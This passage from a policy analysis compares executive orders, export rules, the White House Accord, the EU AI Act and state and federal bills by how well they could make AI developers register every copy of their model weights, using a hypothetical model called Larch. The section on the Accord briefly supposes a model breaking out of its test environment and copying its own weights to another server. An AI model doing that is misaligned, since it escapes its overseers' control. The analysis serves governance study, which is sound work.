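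Two of the three cases concern government bodies listing their own software, and companies guarding secret files may behave differently. An agency gains little from a complete inventory and may be criticized for what is on it. A developer wants to protect its weights, so it might keep a better record than an agency but be less willing to share it. Software in use is also easier to find than a copied file, because someone usually relies on it and will complain if it stops working.

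None of the studies compares similar organisations with and without a statutory duty, so none can measure the effect of a statute. If a law applied only to companies above a certain size, researchers could compare the registries of companies just above the threshold with those of companies just below it. They would need access to the registries and an independent search of each company's storage, and they would have very few companies to compare. Suppose there were five on each side, and three of those covered by the law kept a good registry but only one of the others did. A difference at least that large in the law's favour would arise by chance about one time in four.

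## What executive orders, agreements and statutes can enforce

Without studies that isolate the effect of a statute, the best evidence is the wording of the rules. For a weight registry, five features of a rule matter most: whom it binds, whether officials can demand the records, whether anyone may inspect the machines, what the penalty for a breach is, and how the duty can end.

### The 2023 order and the statute behind it

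President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to make developers of the largest models report on "the ownership and possession of the model weights" and on how they protected the weights. The order set the initial threshold at 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's current threshold (Federal Register, 2023). By the rule of thumb used earlier, Larch would have needed about 240 trillion tokens of training data to reach it. The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23.

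A developer could have answered the question about possession by listing organisations. For Larch, the list would have had two entries, the developer and its cloud partner, although the developer alone had 806 copies.

The order was more exact about computing clusters and cloud customers than about weights. Owners of large clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The order also called for rules that would have required foreign resellers of American cloud services to record each foreign customer's name, means of payment and internet addresses, with the date and time of each access. The same section did not require anyone to report the locations of weights. For weights already on the public internet, the order called only for a consultation and a report.

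The reporting duty rested on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president wide powers to collect information. According to Commerce's notice in the Federal Register (2024), the president can demand reports, make companies keep records, inspect their "premises or property" and take sworn testimony. An official using all of these powers could have asked for Larch's registry and inspected a data centre to verify it, but the order used only the power to demand information.

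Officials may use these powers only to administer or enforce the Act, whose purpose is to keep American industry able to supply the national defence. Commerce argued that the government needed to know how well companies protected their models before it could rely on those models in military products. The same argument might justify demanding a list of copies, since an enemy could study a stolen copy for weaknesses, but a company could have challenged such a demand in court.

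Under the Act, a person who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large developer, but the risk of prison might concern the executive responsible for the report.

### The reporting rule that Commerce never finished

Commerce used the power quickly, sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports, each covering the past quarter's activities and the plans for the next six months. Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters* notes that the rule would have applied to "covered U.S. persons", who would also have had to answer the department's questions. A foreign company holding a copy of Larch would presumably have appeared only if the American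 developer reported it.

A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports confirming that nothing had changed. This requirement would have suited weight tracking well because it would have lasted nearly two years, long enough to cover the period when developers tend to lose interest in an old model.

Commerce promised to keep the answers confidential, as the Act requires. That protects companies, but outsiders can't tell how the companies answered the question about weights in the 2024 survey.

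President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The order had lasted less than 15 months. Commerce hadn't finished the reporting rule, and after the revocation it no longer had instructions to do so. A finished rule would probably have survived a little longer, because an agency usually has to propose and explain a repeal before it takes effect.

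### The export rule on closed weights

For a few months, export law gave controls on weights a firmer legal basis. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Besides restricting advanced chips, the rule required a licence, with exceptions, to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It didn't cover published weights.

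Exporters generally have to keep records of their transactions for five years and show them to officials on request. A developer under the rule would therefore have needed to record which weights left the country and who received them. If one of Larch's three data centres were in Ireland, the record would include the copies sent there but not those in the other two. Such a record would have been only a partial registry, but wilful violations could have brought up to 20 years in prison.

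Companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025, but on 13 May Commerce announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Congress has exempted export rules from most of the usual procedure for making and repealing regulations, so a new administration can drop one almost as easily as an executive order. A statute that lets the government impose a rule doesn't oblige the next administration to keep it.

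Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, wrote after the June 2026 order that a replacement was expected and that models with advanced hacking abilities were strong candidates for control. Commerce still uses its export powers for chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce issued an interim rule on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Commerce could restore a rule on weights in the same way.

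Enforcement can be slow even when the powers are clear. Lau and colleagues describe how Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, over suspected chip smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but Commerce did not restrict the company's access to American exports until November 2026. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Cases about copied weights are likely to be harder, because chips are physical objects that have to be shipped.

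### The voluntary order of June 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June 2026, revived government review of frontier models but made it optional. Developers can let the government examine a model up to 30 days before its full public release. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order expressly disclaims any power to require licenses or permits for new models.

That disclaimer doesn't cover a duty to keep a registry. Such a duty isn't a licence, because a developer could train and release any model as long as it recorded the copies. A president who wanted to impose the duty could still turn to the Defense Production Act, but the June order doesn't use the Act that way.

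NTD's *Trump Signs AI ‘Cyber Defense’ Executive Order* (2026) quotes the order's terms for the government's review, in which developers would give access with "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection". These terms protect a model during the review, but they don't set a standard for the copies the developer keeps on its own machines.

The review could create more copies to track if "access" means handing over Larch's weights rather than providing an account for sending it questions. The developer would then have a copy on machines it may not be able to inspect, the same problem OpenAI has at Los Alamos. Any agreement should therefore specify who counts the government's copies and when staff must erase them.

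Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) gives 1 August 2026 as the deadline for agencies to design the framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order as an important step, according to Fortune (2026), but Conner noted that the administration still hadn't published the framework by October. This left the government without a framework to hold companies to, and companies had no way to enforce the deadline.

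### The White House Accord

The one-page Accord of 29 September 2026 contains four commitments, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. None of them mentions weights, copies or records of either. The Accord's controls cover how models behave, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They would clearly cover a model that broke out of its test environment and copied its own weights to another server, but probably not an engineer who left a copy of Larch on a forgotten machine.

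The Accord also leaves a gap in weight tracking because Microsoft and Amazon, which have both held other developers' weights, made no promise under it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign. Amazon runs Claude on its own platform, and OpenAI has said that it shared unreleased weights with Microsoft.

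The Accord gained deadlines in December. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists what the companies agreed with the White House. They are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have a board committee meet and review compliance. The deadlines make these promises easier to check, and outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has announced an auditor.

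The scope of the audit is less clear. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the document specifies neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. One company could ask its auditor to search for unlisted copies of weights, another could ask only for a review of its tests for dangerous behaviour, and both could say they had kept the promise.

### How a company can rewrite its own promise

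A developer can change its own safety policy more easily than a president can replace an order. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, so Anthropic would no longer necessarily pause when it had no significant lead over a competitor.

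Whether or not its reasons were good, nobody outside the company could hold it to the old text. The same would be true of a promise to register every copy. If reconciliation became expensive, Larch's developer could rewrite the policy to cover only copies in the archive and immediately be back in full compliance.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act is much harder to withdraw, because changing it takes a vote of the European Parliament and the agreement of member states' governments. Its binding text on security is brief. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A recital, which explains the law but imposes no duty, lists "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" as one way to do this. The Act doesn't mention a registry of copies; only the voluntary code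 does.

The Commission can still ask for one under powers it has been able to use since August 2026. If the Commission asked Larch's developer how many copies existed and where, the developer would have to answer even if it had never signed the code. The Commission's right of access to a model lets it test the model but gives it no general right to search the company's disks, so access alone wouldn't reveal a copy that the registry had missed.

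The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. The second ground matters more for registries. Officials might struggle to prove that a missing registry made security inadequate, but they would find it much easier to prove an answer wrong if it listed 500 copies and the company's own logs listed 806.

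### The state laws

California's SB 53 contains the clearest statutory language about weights in the United States. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The law doesn't require a registry, though a developer might well mention one in its framework.

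SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Someone could copy Larch and keep it on a drive for years without triggering that requirement. The EU code is stricter because its five-day deadline applies to a serious security breach even if no one has been hurt.

New York's RAISE Act began with broader wording. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 counted the "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. The governor signed the Act that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it much closer to California's law. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither that first version nor SB 53 requires a developer to list its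 copies.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a wave of state laws that require transparency plans and reports of critical incidents. Only the Illinois law, SB 315, also requires safety audits. If a company's framework described a registry, an auditor could ask to see it. In the autumn of 2026, California passed laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, which could eventually help with the shortage of qualified auditors.

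Penalties differ widely between the EU and California. Suppose Larch's developer has a turnover of $2 billion and a good registry would cost it $3 million a year. Treating dollars and euros as equal, the largest EU fine would be $60 million, so the registry would be cheaper if the developer thought its chance of receiving that fine was more than 5 per cent a year. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. Even a certain penalty for one violation would cost less than the registry, and the attorney general would have to prove more than three violations for the penalties to cost more.

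Real decisions are more complicated, because companies also fear bad publicity and few regulators impose the maximum penalty. But a duty with a small penalty depends mostly on companies' willingness to obey the law.

### The FRONTIER Act

No federal statute sets general safety duties for frontier developers, though several members of Congress want one. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The sponsors' summary of the bill in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, but not a registry of copies.

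The bill came from a 269-page draft that Obernolte released with Representative Lori Trahan in June. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the pair had split the draft so that each part would go to a single committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. But by 1 December, Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without him, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January has to start again in the new Congress, where Democratic majorities will work with a Republican president.

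The rewrite could determine what happens to the state laws. Trahan's office said the July bill would have moved the frontier safety rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level. The new version would override only less strict state laws. If the final text doesn't cover weights, California's sentence on securing them might disappear under the July bill's approach but survive under the new version's.

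One power in the bill would need something like a registry to work. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". To obey such an order, Larch's developer would have to stop 400 serving machines of its own and however many its partner runs. The developer can't stop a copy it doesn't know about. Representative Ted Lieu's proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, which also depends on knowing where the copies are. Lawmakers who want an emergency stop should probably require a list of the machines it has to reach.

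The table compares the instruments on the five features.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Demands for records | Inspection | Cost of a breach | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 with the Defense Production Act | Developers above a computing threshold | Yes | Allowed by the Act, though the order used only reports | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | A president revoked the order |
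| Export rule of January 2025 | Exporters of certain closed weights | Yes, for exports | Officials could inspect export records | Fines, and prison for wilful violations | Commerce withdrew it |
| Order 14409 | No developer | No | Of models that developers offer | None | A president can revoke it |
| White House Accord | Six signatories, morally | No | By an auditor the company hires | Reputation | A signatory can stop following it |
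| Company policy | The company's staff | By managers | As the company chooses | Discipline for staff | The company can rewrite it |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most advanced models in the EU | Yes | Access to models for evaluation | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | New EU legislation |
| SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Incident reports and risk summaries | No routine inspections | Up to $1 million per violation | New state law, or a federal law that overrides it |

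### How a policy can gain legal force

Voluntary policies can still have legal consequences when another law applies to them. The most direct example is SB 53, which requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes. If Larch's developer wrote in its framework that it registered every copy and searched for unlisted ones each quarter, skipping a search could violate the law. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework.

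This gives careful companies a reason to promise less. A developer whose framework mentions only "industry-standard asset management" can keep a poor registry without clearly violating the framework. California also lets the developer weaken its promises, though it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, which makes doing so more embarrassing.

Consumer-protection law applies more widely, though it also depends on what the company has claimed. Baker Botts expects the FTC to compel documents and testimony from executives in its current investigation of AI companies. If Larch's developer told customers that it tracked every copy, the agency could ask to see the registry, but it would have no such claim to test if the company had never mentioned one.

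The agency also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It usually negotiates a settlement, as it did with Everalbum, and the company can face penalties if it later breaks the resulting order. Enforcement is therefore slow and often starts after the harm has occurred.

Governments can move faster as customers, because an agency can refuse to buy from a company that won't accept its terms, and most of those terms don't need new legislation. For example, according to Crowell & Moring, the September orders will require companies that want to work on America.gov, a federal website with an AI chatbot, to meet a zero-data-retention policy. A purchasing contract could similarly require the supplier to list every copy of any model trained on government data. A supplier that knowingly lied about this to get paid could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, a much larger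 threat than anything in the Accord.

However, a purchasing term covers only what the government buys. A developer might keep an excellent registry for the version it sells to agencies and a poor one for everything else, including a far more capable unreleased successor.

Private contracts can fill some of the gaps. The contract between Larch's developer and its cloud partner could let the developer send an auditor and charge the partner a set amount for each unreported copy. At $50,000 a copy, an audit that found 20 would cost the partner $1 million, as much as the largest penalty for one violation in California. But the developer may not want to quarrel with a partner that brings in much of its revenue, and it can choose to forgive the breach, which a public regulator has less reason to do.

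A company's managers can discipline an engineer who copies weights without recording the copy in the registry. That should reduce carelessness, since most people want to keep their jobs. It does little to deter someone who is leaving anyway, and it doesn't help when the managers themselves neglect the registry. SB 53 helps a little when managers are at fault, because it protects employees who report violations of the law to the authorities.

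### The case for voluntary rules

The usual argument for voluntary rules is that they can be agreed faster than laws can be passed. The Accord's signatories agreed in an afternoon. Obernolte called the legislative process "frustratingly slow", and his June draft had produced no law by December.

The 2023 order complicates this argument. Commerce sent its mandatory survey to developers 88 days after President Biden signed the order, while the Accord's first deadline falls 93 days after the companies signed. Using an existing statute can therefore be as quick as making an agreement, even though passing a new statute is slow. Because the Defense Production Act is still available, the government can avoid waiting for Congress without relying on promises.

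Flexibility is a better argument against a statute, but a law can set the aim and leave the details to an agency. Nobody yet knows the best way to count serving copies or how often to search for missing ones, so fixing today's answers in a statute could soon waste everyone's time. Order 14110 let the Secretary of Commerce update its thresholds regularly. A law on registries could similarly require developers to account for every stored copy and let officials revise the methods each year.

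A registry with scanning software and a full-time team would also be a heavier burden for a start-up than for Google. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that large developers could use safety rules to build a "moat" against competitors. SB 53's revenue threshold and the FRONTIER Act's tiers address this by putting most of the duties on the largest developers. The voluntary Accord may also raise antitrust concerns, Crowell & Moring notes, because its signatories plan to meet regularly and write standards together.

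The strongest objection to a legal duty is that a central list of where the weights are stored would be very useful to thieves, but a law doesn't have to create one. The Defense Production Act allows officials to inspect records at a company's premises, so an inspector could compare Larch's registry with its servers and take away only a summary. SB 53 lets companies redact security details from what they publish if they keep the full version for five years. A voluntary scheme has no advantage over these arrangements unless the company also wants to keep its records from the inspector.

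Another plausible argument is that companies will be franker with an auditor who can't have them fined. An engineer may admit to 30 unlisted copies more readily if the admission can't become evidence in court. Regulators could get some of the same benefit by promising leniency for gaps that a company finds and reports itself, while punishing gaps that it hides.

Some supporters of voluntary rules see them only as a beginning. According to the Accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane responded to the June order by calling for safety frameworks that develop through democratic institutions. The commentary *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* argues that industry and government need to agree on what information developers must provide, including reports of model theft. Such an agreement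 would be useful even before a law required it, because officials can't write a sensible reporting rule until someone has defined what a stolen copy is and when a developer should know about it.
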